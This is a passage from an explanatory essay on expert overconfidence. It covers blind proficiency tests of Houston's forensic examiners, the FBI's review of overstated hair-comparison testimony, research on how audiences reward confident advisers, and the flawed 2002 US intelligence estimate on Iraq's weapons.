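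A checker who knows the first examiner's answer can miss even a basic mismatch. In Rhode Island in 2024, three examiners matched items whose class characteristics ruled out a common source. Scientific American reports that one of them examined the items twice and missed the differences both times.

### Fingerprints that the computer failed to find

The laboratory's fingerprint tests exposed a weakness that did not come mainly from the examiners. Staff volunteers left prints on smooth surfaces, and the laboratory entered their full sets of prints in the local police database under false names. *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) covers the results of 144 such cases, containing 376 prints. Examiners made no false matches. When the computer's list of candidates included the right person, they wrongly rejected that person only twice.

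But the list included the right person in only 41.7% of the searches where that person was in the database. According to CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, examiners reported no match for 41% of the test prints even though the source was on file. In most of these cases, the examiner had never seen the right print. So detectives who take "no match" to mean the culprit isn't in the database will often be wrong, and neither they nor the examiner is likely to discover this from a real case.

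These tests can't show how well Houston's examiners would handle the lookalike prints that a search of a huge national database can produce. To keep its volunteers' prints out of the state and federal systems, the laboratory based the tests only on property and other nonviolent crimes, for which its examiners search a local database.

### How to count an inconclusive answer

Whether firearms examiners look accurate depends heavily on how researchers treat inconclusive answers. In the invented example below, two examiners each compare 100 pairs of bullets, each pair fired from two different guns.

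| | Cautious examiner | Bold examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identifications | 2 | 5 |
| Correct eliminations | 48 | 90 |
| Inconclusive | 50 | 5 |
| Error rate if inconclusives count as correct | 2% | 5% |
| Error rate if they are left out | 4% | 5.3% |
| Error rate if they count as errors | 52% | 10% |

The cautious examiner looks better on two of the measures and far worse on the other. Real results can shift just as much depending on the measure. In a 2023 experiment, 228 American examiners compared cartridge cases and were right more than 99% of the time when they gave a definite answer. When the researchers included inconclusive answers in the total, the examiners correctly identified 93.4% of the same-gun pairs but correctly eliminated only 63.5% of the different-gun pairs.

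Neuman and colleagues defend the inconclusive answer by comparing it to the detection limit of a blood test. A laboratory can't tell whether a drug is present below a certain concentration, and an examiner can't tell whether two bullets match if the marks on them are too poor. Bullets in real cases hit walls and bones, and some guns barely mark the bullets they fire. An examiner who had to choose between "same gun" and "different guns" would sometimes have to guess, and a wrong guess could help convict someone.

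Critics respond that an examiner can avoid every error by never committing to an answer. Maria Cuellar, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Undark in *Rifling Through the Evidence* that she would not give credit to a student who answered "inconclusive" on an exam. Inconclusive answers can also hurt innocent suspects. If examiners fail to rule out a suspect's gun when another gun fired the bullet, the suspect loses helpful evidence.

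Jurors may also misunderstand an "inconclusive" result. Houston examiners gave that answer for 74% of the different-gun pairs and 31% of the same-gun pairs. For that mix of evidence, an inconclusive result was therefore 2.4 times as likely when the guns were different, which makes it modest evidence against a match. But a juror who hears that the examiner "could not exclude" the defendant's gun may take it as evidence for a match.

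It makes most sense to measure overconfidence by how often definite answers are wrong, leaving out inconclusive ones, because an examiner who says "I can't tell" hasn't claimed to know. Inconclusive answers need a separate check, since an examiner who often gives them when the marks are clear is underconfident or poorly trained. The Houston results don't allow that check because staff did not consistently record beforehand which comparisons they expected to be inconclusive.

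Scurich and Albright propose that examiners rate their confidence in every judgement. At present, two examiners who are 60% and 90% sure of a match might both report "inconclusive". With ratings, researchers could measure each examiner's calibration.

### When examiners know it is a test

Examiners in Houston recognised some of the disguised tests, so researchers could compare those with the tests that went unrecognised. *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), by Scurich with members of the Houston laboratory, is named after people's tendency to behave differently when observed. According to Undark, the paper's main finding was that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they had realised that a case was a test.

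If that is right, studies of volunteers may make examiners look more careful than they are in ordinary work. But only three of the 11 examiners recognised any of the tests, and some did so because something about the evidence was odd. The recognised cases may have been harder to compare. Other researchers dispute the analysis, and the journal's editor told Undark that the journal had begun investigating concerns about the paper.

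The main studies of examiners who knew they were being tested have mostly found few false matches. In the latest large fingerprint study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) gave each of 156 examiners 100 pairs of prints, using candidates from searches of the FBI's database. Examiners identified 62.6% of the true matches, and the false positive rate was 0.29%. Scurich and Albright write that the large firearms studies reported error rates below 1%. According to *A call for open science in forensics*, the largest of these was the FBI-sponsored study that Monson and colleagues describe, with results from 173 volunteers.

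A commercial bullet test in 2023 gave a very different result. Participants had to say whether any of four bullets came from a particular gun, and none did. One bullet was easy to rule out because it came from a different type of gun. On the other three, about 280 participants gave 161 wrong identifications, 272 correct eliminations and 407 inconclusive answers. The error rate is 19% if inconclusive answers count as correct, 68% if they count as errors, and 37% if they are left out.

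A committee of the firearms examiners' professional association investigated and found no sign of swapped samples. Some examiners had assumed that the kit must contain a match. Others had misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive answers and guessed, so some wrong answers came from people who weren't sure. The bullets in some kits also carried clearer marks than those in others. Even so, many examiners gave definite answers on difficult bullets when they shouldn't have.

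Cuellar and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, reviewed the published firearms studies and concluded that none can give a trustworthy error rate because of flaws in design and analysis. The evidence on fingerprints is stronger. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, accept that fingerprint examiners can be very accurate, but note that the evidence for this comes mainly from three large studies and that examiners don't follow a standard method.

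### Accurate without much feedback

Fingerprint examiners seem to be rarely wrong when they declare a match, which suggests that sparse feedback doesn't lead to severe overconfidence everywhere. In the study by Hicklin and colleagues, each examiner saw 20 matching pairs and 80 non-matching ones. At the published rates, an examiner would average about 12.5 correct identifications and at most about 0.2 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the declared matches were wrong. In the autopsy study, doctors who were completely certain of a diagnosis were wrong much more often, even allowing for the study's strict standard.

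This counts against the strongest version of the feedback explanation. Examiners may not need to learn the outcomes of their cases to do well on clear prints, because they can practise on prints of known origin during training. They can also decline to answer when a comparison looks hard, which a doctor with a sick patient often cannot do.

The 2023 bullet test fits a narrower version of the claim, in which people without feedback do well on familiar material but don't know the limits of their skill. Kahneman and Klein's idea of fractionated expertise predicts this pattern. Easy test kits would not correct the problem, because examiners who always pass never find out which comparisons they should have declined.

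Nobody has shown that Houston's tests make examiners better judges of their own reliability. The published firearms results contain no confidence ratings and no comparison with examiners who did not take the tests. Feedback remained scarce. The laboratory aimed for one mock firearms case a month among all its examiners, and two of the 11 led only one such case in five and a half years. The examiners also had no errors to learn from. The Commission wanted some tests to be hard enough to cause frequent mistakes, since a laboratory can't find the limits of a method that never fails. Houston did choose difficult material, but its examiners responded with inconclusive answers that the laboratory accepted.

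Neuman and colleagues say the programme gives examiners more confidence in court. Good results may justify some of that confidence, but an examiner who cites a perfect record on 37 definite answers about different guns could easily claim too much.

### Why few laboratories have followed

A US government census found that only about 10% of publicly funded crime laboratories did any blind testing in 2014. The Commission said in 2016 that the Netherlands Forensic Institute had a programme like Houston's. But in 2022 Neuman and colleagues still knew of few laboratories that had tried blind testing and published the results.

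The materials for mock cases needn't cost much. In 2018 Houston spent nothing on supplies for its mock firearms cases, compared with $2,245 on commercial firearms tests, although its toxicology samples cost almost $29,000. Staff time is the larger expense. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff, whom a small laboratory may be unable to spare.

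Keeping a test secret is harder where examiners talk directly to detectives and read police reports, because the police then have to help invent a convincing case. In Houston, case managers handle communication between examiners and police, so they can pass on a mock case like any other. The Commission noted that some people may object to police officers creating false evidence even for a test, and that rules on access to fingerprint and DNA databases may not clearly permit such tests.

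Laboratories also have reason to fear the results. Prosecutors may have to disclose an examiner's mistakes to the defence, who could use errors on deliberately hard tests to discredit the examiner's work in an easy case. The Commission urged judges to admit such results only in narrow circumstances and with a careful explanation. Without that protection, a laboratory that tests its examiners properly could look worse in court than one that buys easy kits and reports no errors.

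## Hair comparison testimony and the rewards for sounding certain

An examiner who admits mistakes can look worse in court than one who reports none, and admitting doubt may have the same effect. The FBI's hair examiners rarely admitted much doubt. In 2012 the FBI and the Justice Department began reviewing decades of their testimony with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. The first results, announced in April 2015, show that nearly all the examiners had overstated to juries what hair comparison can show. It is harder to establish whether they did so because courts reward certainty.

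### What a hair can show

Before DNA tests on hair were common, an examiner would use a microscope to compare a hair from a crime scene with hairs from a suspect, often about 50. Hairs from one head differ from each other, and hairs from different people can look alike. Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023) explain in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* that an examiner could say the suspect might have left the hair, but that nobody knew how many other people might have left it too.

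Specialists understood this long before the review. Barry Gaudette, a prominent researcher on hair comparison, argued in 1976 that examiners should not name one person as the source of a hair, and senior FBI staff had accepted this by 1985. But FBI examiners kept implying in court into the 1990s that a hair came from a particular person.

At Santae Tribble's murder trial in Washington in 1980, an FBI examiner testified that a hair in a stocking found near the scene was Tribble's. The prosecutor told the jury there was perhaps one chance in ten million that it was someone else's. DNA tests in 2012 showed that none of the 13 hairs from the stocking were Tribble's and that one came from a dog. According to NACDL, the FBI began its review because DNA had cleared Tribble and two other men, Donald Gates and Kirk Odom, after each had spent more than 20 years in prison.

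### How the reviewers chose and read the transcripts

By March 2015 the FBI had identified about 21,700 cases with hair evidence. It kept those from before 2000 in which the comparison pointed to the defendant, the defendant was convicted and nobody had tested DNA. That left around 3,000. Reviewers had read about 500 of these when the FBI announced the first results, and 268 included trial testimony against the defendant.

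The reviewers looked for three kinds of overstatement. An examiner might say or imply that a hair could have come from only one person. He might give a probability that had no scientific basis, either as a number or in words such as "very remote". Or he might use his own experience as proof of accuracy.

Michael Malone, an FBI examiner, did the last of these at a kidnapping trial in 1990. He said that in 10,000 comparisons he had met only two cases in which he couldn't tell two people's hairs apart. But examiners don't know whose hair they have in a real case. If Malone wrongly matched two people's hairs and nobody corrected him, he would have counted the error as a success, so his count couldn't show how accurate he was.

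| Documents reviewed | Total | With at least one overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Trial transcripts, March 2015 | 268 | 257 (96%) |
| Trial transcripts, June 2018 | 484 | 450 (93%) |
| Written laboratory reports, June 2018 | 1,729 | 856 (50%) |

According to the 2015 announcement, 26 of 28 examiners had overstated the evidence in testimony or a written report. NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* reports that at least 35 of the 268 defendants received death sentences, and that 33 of those trials contained errors. Fourteen people in the affected cases had since been executed or died in prison, according to The Intercept's *Five Disturbing Things You Didn’t Know About Forensic “Science”* (2015).

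Reviewers counted a transcript as faulty if it contained a single overstatement, even if the examiner also warned that hair comparison can't positively identify anyone. But the 450 faulty transcripts contained more than 2,000 overstatements, so isolated careless phrases can't explain most of the problem. Outsiders can't check the count, because the FBI has released neither the names of the cases nor the transcripts. At least one decision was disputed. The FBI's reviewers initially accepted the testimony against a man named Joseph Sledge, while NACDL and the Innocence Project thought it overstated the evidence.

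### Overstated testimony and wrong comparisons

The 96% figure isn't the rate at which examiners matched the wrong person's hair, since an examiner can exaggerate a correct comparison or describe a wrong one in careful terms. At Odom's trial for rape in 1981, an FBI specialist testified that a hair on the victim's nightgown was consistent with Odom's. Tucker (2015), in *FBI hair analysis problems reveal limits of forensic science*, reports that DNA testing some 30 years later showed it wasn't his. The two hairs may have looked alike, in which case the examiner saw correctly but the method couldn't tell the two men apart.

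The best estimate of how often such associations were wrong comes from FBI cases. In 2002 Max Houck and Bruce Budowle published a comparison of microscope results with tests of mitochondrial DNA, which is inherited from the mother. Examiners had linked 80 hairs to a particular person, and the DNA ruled that person out as the source of nine, or 11%. With only 80 hairs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 20%. A juror who heard that there was only a "very remote" chance of another source would probably have imagined a chance much smaller than one in nine.

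That rate also depends on how often the police had the right suspect. Suppose an examiner links the hair to the suspect every time the suspect left it, and 10% of the time when someone else did. Then 9% of the links are wrong if half the suspects left the hair, and 47% are wrong if only one in ten did.

Examiners do have some skill. A bibliography from NIST, the US standards agency, describes tests with twins' hair in which two examiners correctly excluded 47 and 49 of 52 samples. Examiners did much worse in cases that later ended in exoneration. Cole and colleagues found 166 such cases in which an examiner had either linked a hair to the innocent defendant's side of the case or excluded it, and in 117 of them the examiner had linked it. But this sample makes hair comparison look worse than it was, because innocent suspects whom it excluded were less likely to be convicted and so to appear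 in the sample.

### What happened to the convictions

The Justice Department agreed to notify defendants or their lawyers of the errors, but defendants still had to persuade a court to reopen their cases. As of 2023, most of the 257 convictions from the 2015 count still stood. Some of those defendants may be guilty, and other evidence may have been strong enough to convict them without the hair testimony.

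A Massachusetts judge granted George Perrot a new trial in 2016. According to the Committee for Public Counsel Services' *Hair Microscopy* (2018), this was the first new trial in the country based on changes in hair science without DNA evidence of innocence. Perrot was exonerated in 2017. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled for Dennis Butler, finding that the government had used evidence it knew or should have known was false (Techdirt, *After 48 Years, DC Appeals Court Overturns Murder Conviction*, 2020).

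Other courts refused relief. In 2022 the Arkansas Supreme Court rejected Lonnie Strawhacker's appeal, although prosecutors had told his jury that Malone's hair testimony was the "fatal blow". Gerald Murray, a death-row prisoner in Florida, was still seeking a new trial when The Marshall Project (2023) visited him. He said his conviction depended on hair analysis and a jailhouse informant.

### Why examiners said more in court than on paper

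Prosecutors want expert testimony that helps them win. An expert who says "I can't tell you how many other people this fits" helps the defence challenge the evidence and may seem to have wasted the jury's time. One who says "I have never seen two people's hair look the same" sounds useful. Nobody else in the courtroom knows whose hair it is, so the jury can't penalise the more confident expert for being wrong.

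Examiners overstated more at trial than in their written reports, as we would expect if this pressure matters. In the Emerson Stevens case, for example, the examiner Myron Scholberg wrote in his report only that a hair was like the victim's and could have come from her. At trial he repeated this, but also said the hair had "a unique pattern".

However, a trial also gives an examiner more opportunities to say something wrong. Suppose a report contains one conclusion, with a 50% chance of overstatement, and testimony gives the examiner four independent chances to make the same mistake. The share of transcripts with at least one overstatement would be

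1 − 0.5⁴ = 94%

That is close to the 93% the reviewers found, without any added pressure in court. The reports and transcripts also came largely from different cases. Many reports may have come from cases that ended in guilty pleas, while weaker or more contested cases went to trial.

State and local examiners testified in the same kind of trial but overstated their evidence less often. Cole and colleagues found overstatement in 39% of 99 exoneration cases with hair evidence from outside the FBI, and the Texas Forensic Science Commission found it in 25 of 58 trials (43%). So the courtroom setting alone can't explain the FBI's much higher rate. A study commissioned by the FBI blamed weak leadership and overconfident laboratory management, and found that hair examiners saw themselves as detectives rather than impartial scientists. The Inspector General had also found overconfidence among the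 FBI's fingerprint examiners.

It is unclear how many of the examiners believed what they said. Their more cautious reports suggest that some knew the limits and ignored them in court. If so, they misreported their reliability rather than misjudging it. But James Robertson, a hair expert who met FBI examiners in the 1980s, remembered their "almost robotic" belief in their work. An examiner can also start with a justified doubt and lose it under questioning. At Drew Whitley's murder trial in 1989, Dorothy Menges first said that the hair fragments were too small for her to call them consistent with Whitley's. The judge pressed her for a clear answer, and she eventually agreed that they were consistent.

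### What an honest witness could have said

The reviewing organisations agreed that the science could support an examiner saying that a person belonged to "a pool of people of unknown size" who might have left the hair. This is accurate but helps jurors little, because the pool could contain ten people or ten million. The examiner could say more plainly that the hair looks like the defendant's, but that an unknown number of other people may have hair that looks the same. After 2002, the examiner could have added that DNA had contradicted nine of 80 such links.

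A careful statement may still mislead jurors. At Steven Avery's 1985 rape trial in Wisconsin, the state's expert said a hair was "consistent" with the victim's. She conceded that many people's hairs are consistent with one another and that she could say only that a common source was "not impossible". The jury convicted Avery, who was innocent, though it may have given the hair little weight because the victim had also identified him.

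In a 2009 experiment, Dawn McQuiston-Surrett and Michael Saks found that testimony about a "match" damaged the defence as much as testimony that hairs were "similar in all microscopic characteristics". If that holds, examiners who exaggerated gained less than they might have expected. Cole and colleagues think the mere presence of hair evidence may matter more than its wording. Their own figures can't settle this because they include no acquittals, so nobody can tell how many innocent defendants careful testimony saved from conviction.

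### When audiences reward confidence

Outside the courtroom, people often do prefer the adviser who sounds surer. Paul Price and Eric Stone (2004) showed people forecasts from two fictional financial advisers, who each gave the probability that various stocks would rise. One adviser's forecasts were moderate and well calibrated, while the other's were more extreme and overconfident. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, whom they thought more knowledgeable and more often right. Price and Stone called this a confidence heuristic, in which people use confidence as a shortcut for judging knowledge.

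Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore (2011) studied whether this preference makes advisers more confident. Volunteers earned money by guessing people's weight from photographs. In each of eight rounds they could buy advice from one of four advisers, and they saw how confident each adviser was before they saw the advice. More confident advisers sold more advice, and advisers claimed more precision as the rounds went on. This increase disappeared when buyers could only accept or refuse advice from a single adviser, which suggests that competition caused it.

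Buyers in that experiment learned the true weights, and in later rounds they tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confident advisers outweighed this. Overconfidence can therefore remain profitable even when errors are visible, at least over a few rounds with small stakes, where one wrong guess could easily be bad luck.

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) ran two experiments in which people judged the credibility of witnesses, some of whom had made a mistake. A mistake hurt a witness's credibility more if she had been confident about the point she got wrong, and afterward a less confident witness could seem more credible than a confident one. In 2008 Tenney and colleagues had people choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident, and found that they trusted the one whose confidence had matched her accuracy. People in these studies took confidence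 as a sign of knowledge when they had no other evidence, but checked it against the witness's accuracy when they could.

Sunita Sah, Moore and Robert MacCoun (2013) varied whether people could check advisers' past accuracy. When people saw the advisers' records, confident but inaccurate advisers lost credibility. When the records were missing or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. People were also less willing to pay for the records of confident advisers, which would have exposed the inaccurate ones.

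A simple model shows why hidden errors make such a difference. Suppose an expert gains *G* each time she sounds certain and loses *L* each time someone exposes her as wrong. If a share *e* of her answers is wrong and people discover a share *q* of those errors, false certainty pays whenever

*G* > *e* × *q* × *L*

If an examiner has the 11% error rate from the hair study and people discover every error, the loss from each discovered error must be at least nine times the gain from sounding certain to deter her from doing it. If people discover only one error in a hundred, the loss must be about 900 times the gain. DNA testing exposed some of the hair examiners' errors, but often not for 20 or 30 years, when the examiner was unlikely to suffer much for them.

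Experts may lose little standing when their errors are exposed if they never made a checkable claim. In three studies published in 2013, Jessica Kennedy, Cameron Anderson and Moore found that groups still viewed overconfident members positively after learning how they had really performed. In a 2019 series of experiments by Tenney and colleagues, people who had claimed in words to be good at a task lost standing when their results were poor, while people who had only looked and sounded confident usually kept their advantage. A witness who calls a match certain makes a claim that later evidence can contradict, and so risks much more than one who says "consistent with" in an assured voice.

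### How patients react to a doctor's doubts

Doctors also have to decide whether to share their doubts with people who can't easily check the answer. Jane Ogden and colleagues surveyed general practitioners and about 550 patients in Britain in 2002. Patients said that remarks such as "Let's see what happens" would damage their confidence in a doctor. They reacted much better to a doctor who looked something up or asked a colleague. The survey recorded how patients expected to feel, not how they behaved.

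In 2018 Viraj Bhise and colleagues gave 71 participants one of three versions of a doctor's explanation to a patient's family. In the first, the doctor said he was unsure of the diagnosis. In the other two he conveyed the uncertainty indirectly, by naming either several possible diagnoses or the most likely ones. Participants given the first version thought the doctor less competent, trusted him less and were less inclined to follow his advice than those given the others, although all three versions conveyed much the same uncertainty. This may be because a doctor who lists possible diagnoses also shows knowledge.

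Findings from real consultations are more encouraging. Geoffrey Gordon and colleagues (2000) recorded clinic visits and found that doctors expressed uncertainty in about 70% of them. Patients tended to be more satisfied after those visits. The doctors who admitted doubt also gave more information and did more to involve their patients, which may be why their patients were more satisfied.

A larger set of experiments supports this distinction between uncertain advice and an adviser who seems unsure. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain future events such as sports results. People preferred advisers who spoke confidently, but they did not generally rate advisers lower for giving probabilities instead of a definite prediction. So a doctor might keep a patient's trust by saying "There's about a 70% chance this is pneumonia,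 and here is how we'll find out", but lose it by saying "I'm not really sure".

### Rules on what experts may say

Since audiences can't easily punish overstatement, the Justice Department has tried to ban it. In a document on hair comparison, the department tells examiners that the science does not support naming a single source, attaching a statistical weight to a finding or claiming a zero error rate. Starting in 2018, it adopted similar rules for several forensic disciplines, called Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports. These rules also forbid examiners to claim 100% certainty or, as Malone had done, to cite the number of comparisons in their career as a direct measure of accuracy.

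These rules apply to the department's own examiners, but state and local laboratories handle most criminal cases. The rules also let fingerprint and firearms examiners declare that two items have the same source, as long as they avoid the banned claims. The experiment on hair testimony gives reason to doubt that milder wording will change verdicts much. Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell found something similar in two fingerprint studies in 2013. How an examiner phrased a match had little effect on people's judgements of guilt, but people gave the match less weight if the examiner admitted that he could be mistaken. Telling jurors how often examiners are wrong may therefore help more than restricting how examiners describe a match.

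An amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony in federal courts, gave judges more responsibility when it took effect on December 1, 2023. The side that offers an expert must now show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's standards. One standard is that the opinion itself must reflect a reliable application of the expert's method, so a sound method is no longer enough if the expert exaggerates the conclusion. According to an official note to the amendment, forensic experts should avoid claims of absolute certainty when their method is subjective, and judges should, where possible, receive an estimate of the method's error rate.

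Some courts have become stricter. In 2023 Maryland's highest court ruled that a firearms examiner should not have told a jury that bullets came from the defendant's gun, because the evidence showed only that they were consistent with it. That ruling applied state law and came before the federal amendment took effect. In a 2025 case about whether a weedkiller caused cancer, a federal appeals court said that the amended rule contains no presumption in favour of admitting expert testimony. Both decisions concern what judges allow, so someone would still have to read a large sample of recent transcripts, as the FBI's reviewers did with the old ones, to find out whether examiners now claim less.

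## The 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons

Unlike the FBI's fingerprint examiners, US intelligence analysts could report a judgement with high, moderate or low confidence, and an agency that disagreed with the others could print its dissent beside their view. In October 2002, less than six months before the United States invaded Iraq, the agencies used both options in an estimate of Iraq's weapons, but they were still wrong on nearly every main point.

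A National Intelligence Estimate is the agencies' most authoritative joint judgement on a question. Two official inquiries examined how the agencies had reached this one. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, usually called the WMD (weapons of mass destruction) Commission, reported in 2005. The Arms Control Association reported that the commission told President George W. Bush the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements.

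### What the agencies judged

The table compares some of the agencies' declassified *Key Judgments* (2002) with what the Iraq Survey Group found when it searched the country after the invasion. The group's findings are taken from the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq.

| Judgement in October 2002 | Stated confidence | Finding after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq has biological weapons | High | Iraq had destroyed its weapons, and probably its bulk agent, in 1991 and 1992 |
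| Iraq has chemical weapons | High | No substantial stockpiles and no credible sign of renewed production |
| Iraq has missiles that exceed the UN's range limit | High | Correct |
| Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear programme and is likely to have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | Iraq had not tried to rebuild the programme after 1991 |

The estimate gave no number for "high confidence", and the WMD Commission thought the agencies had not explained their confidence levels well. Four judgements from one document can't show how well calibrated the agencies were, particularly as their errors were connected. Most of the evidence for biological weapons came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile germ factories. A senior analyst of chemical weapons told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been drifting towards the view that Iraq had little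 chemical weapons activity. Curveball's reports pushed them back, because the analysts assumed that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

Analysts also built judgements on top of one another, which both inquiries called layering. They thought a certain type of tanker truck might be a sign of chemical weapons. When satellite images showed such trucks at ammunition depots, they judged that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, and from this they concluded that it had recently made more. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure of each of these three steps, given the one before. The chance that all three are right is

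0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

If each new report treats the previous step as settled, its readers will think the conclusion is 80% likely.

### Aluminium tubes for centrifuges or rockets

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in a tube called a rotor. The heavier atoms move outwards, so the gas nearer the centre contains more of the lighter kind that bombs need. Rotors have to be strong, precisely made and usually thin-walled.

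In 2001 US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy. On April 10 the CIA reported that the tubes had little use except in uranium enrichment. A day later the Department of Energy, the government's main centre of nuclear expertise, published its view that the tubes were barely wide enough for practical centrifuges and were more likely to be for conventional weapons. By May 9 the department had found that Iraq had previously bought similar tubes to make rockets.

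The CIA argued that the tubes matched a centrifuge that the scientist Gernot Zippe designed in the 1950s. But the dimensions that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence collected match Iraq's own rocket much more closely.

| | Tubes Iraq wanted | Iraq's existing 81 mm rocket | Zippe's centrifuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | Similar |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | Less than 1 mm |
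| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | Less than half as long |

The rocket also used the same alloy. Iraq had declared all this to UN inspectors in 1996.

The CIA had some reasons for suspicion. Every agency agreed that the tubes could be turned into rotors. Iraq wanted them made more precisely than rockets seemed to require, and it bought them through middlemen to hide their destination. But UN rules barred Iraq from importing the tubes for either purpose, so it had to hide the purchase anyway. Engineers who designed American rockets told Senate staff that inexperienced engineers often ask for more precision than they need. The Energy Department also calculated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this size to make one bomb a year, but was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000.

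The CIA's confidence grew when the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official experts on conventional weapons, said the tubes were poor choices for rockets. But the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the most important fact, the dimensions of Iraq's existing rocket.

According to the WMD Commission, a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. In early September 2002 the agency turned the idea down because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The CIA's centrifuge analyst, however, told Senate staff that he had tried twice to get information from the foreign government and received nothing. The CIA did not obtain the specifications until well after the invasion began.

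When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. Iraq would have said the same whether or not it was true, so the statement was not evidence for either explanation. The match with the existing rocket was evidence, however. Suppose an analyst begins 80% sure that the tubes are for centrifuges. She thinks tubes for rockets would match the old design 90% of the time, and tubes for centrifuges 10% of the time, by coincidence or as a disguise. After learning of the match, her confidence should fall to

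0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 31%

An analyst who expects Iraq to disguise everything will think the match equally likely under both explanations, and so will remain 80% sure. The WMD Commission concluded that some analysts had reached a position that no evidence could disprove.

The Iraq Survey Group later found that Iraq's rocket programme best explained the tubes. It noted some oddities, such as Iraq accepting lower-quality tubes for the same rockets shortly before the war. But it also found that the lead production engineer had tightened the specifications because he feared blame for rejected tubes or parts.

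### Where readers could find the dissent

The agencies disagreed both about the tubes and about whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, Defense Intelligence Agency and two others | Yes | Yes, and the tubes were essential evidence |
| Department of Energy | Probably not | Yes, on other evidence |
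| State Department's intelligence bureau | Probably not | The evidence was inadequate |

The phrase "most agencies" obscured a disagreement about why they believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency said they would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The Energy Department reached it while rejecting the tubes as evidence, relying partly on reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger, which turned out to rest on forged documents. If the Energy Department was right about the tubes, and the CIA was right that the other evidence was too weak, then there was not enough evidence to conclude that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. Only the State Department's bureau judged the evidence insufficient.

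In the classified summary, the Energy Department's dissent about the tubes was one sentence in brackets. The State Department's view appeared in a box at the end, and both departments had longer passages in the body of the 90-page document. A reader of the whole summary would have seen that the centrifuge experts disagreed, but not that the rocket experts lacked basic information.

The public learned less from the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), an unclassified paper issued that October. It acknowledged that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons but did not identify their agencies. It also stated as fact that Iraq had continued its weapons programmes, whereas the classified summary introduced this claim with "We judge". The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the words that the public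 version left out. The White House did not release the classified key judgements until July 2003, after the invasion.

Even the head of the CIA, George Tenet, told senators that he had not known about the dispute over the tubes until mid-September 2002, almost a year and a half after it began.

### The lesson analysts drew from 1991

In November 1990 US agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been much closer to having one than they had believed. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, they learned that they had also underestimated its biological weapons.

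This feedback was accurate, and analysts learned from it that Iraq was good at hiding weapons. But the Gulf War and the inspections that followed had changed Iraq. Bombing had wrecked most of its main nuclear sites, and Saddam had ended the programme. Analysts applied a lesson from 1990 to a different situation, which is how Hogarth's "wicked" environments mislead people. They were also more likely to hear about underestimates than overestimates, because it was easier to learn of a weapons programme they had missed than to confirm that a suspected one didn't exist.

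The agencies had relied heavily on UN inspectors in Iraq. After the inspectors left in 1998, the agencies had to work from satellite images, purchase records and defectors' stories. The WMD Commission found that satellite collection on Iraq's suspected weapons programmes more than doubled from 2001 to 2002. Analysts did not know how much it had increased, so when they saw more activity in the images, they took it as a sign that Iraq was doing more. Much of the apparent increase in activity may have come from taking more pictures.

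The loss of inspectors helps explain why analysts were so confident in October 2002, but not why they stayed confident after inspectors returned that November and found no active weapons programmes. In March 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the head of the UN's nuclear agency reported no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The CIA had rejected the agency's findings on the tubes and suggested that Iraq was fooling the inspectors. The FBI responded similarly when Spanish police disagreed that a fingerprint was Brandon Mayfield's.

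Analysts were right that a failed search doesn't prove there are no weapons, but it should still have made them less sure. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that Iraq has hidden weapons, and thinks that a search would miss them 60% of the time. If the search finds nothing, her confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2) = 71%

After three independent searches find nothing, analysts' confidence that Iraq has weapons should be 46%. If they treat each empty search as further proof of Iraq's skill at hiding weapons, their confidence may never fall.

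### An estimate written in three weeks

Senator Richard Durbin asked for the estimate on September 9, 2002. The agencies received a draft on September 23, met for a day on September 25 to discuss it and approved the final version on October 1. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which manages such estimates, told Senate staff that an estimate typically takes three to six months.

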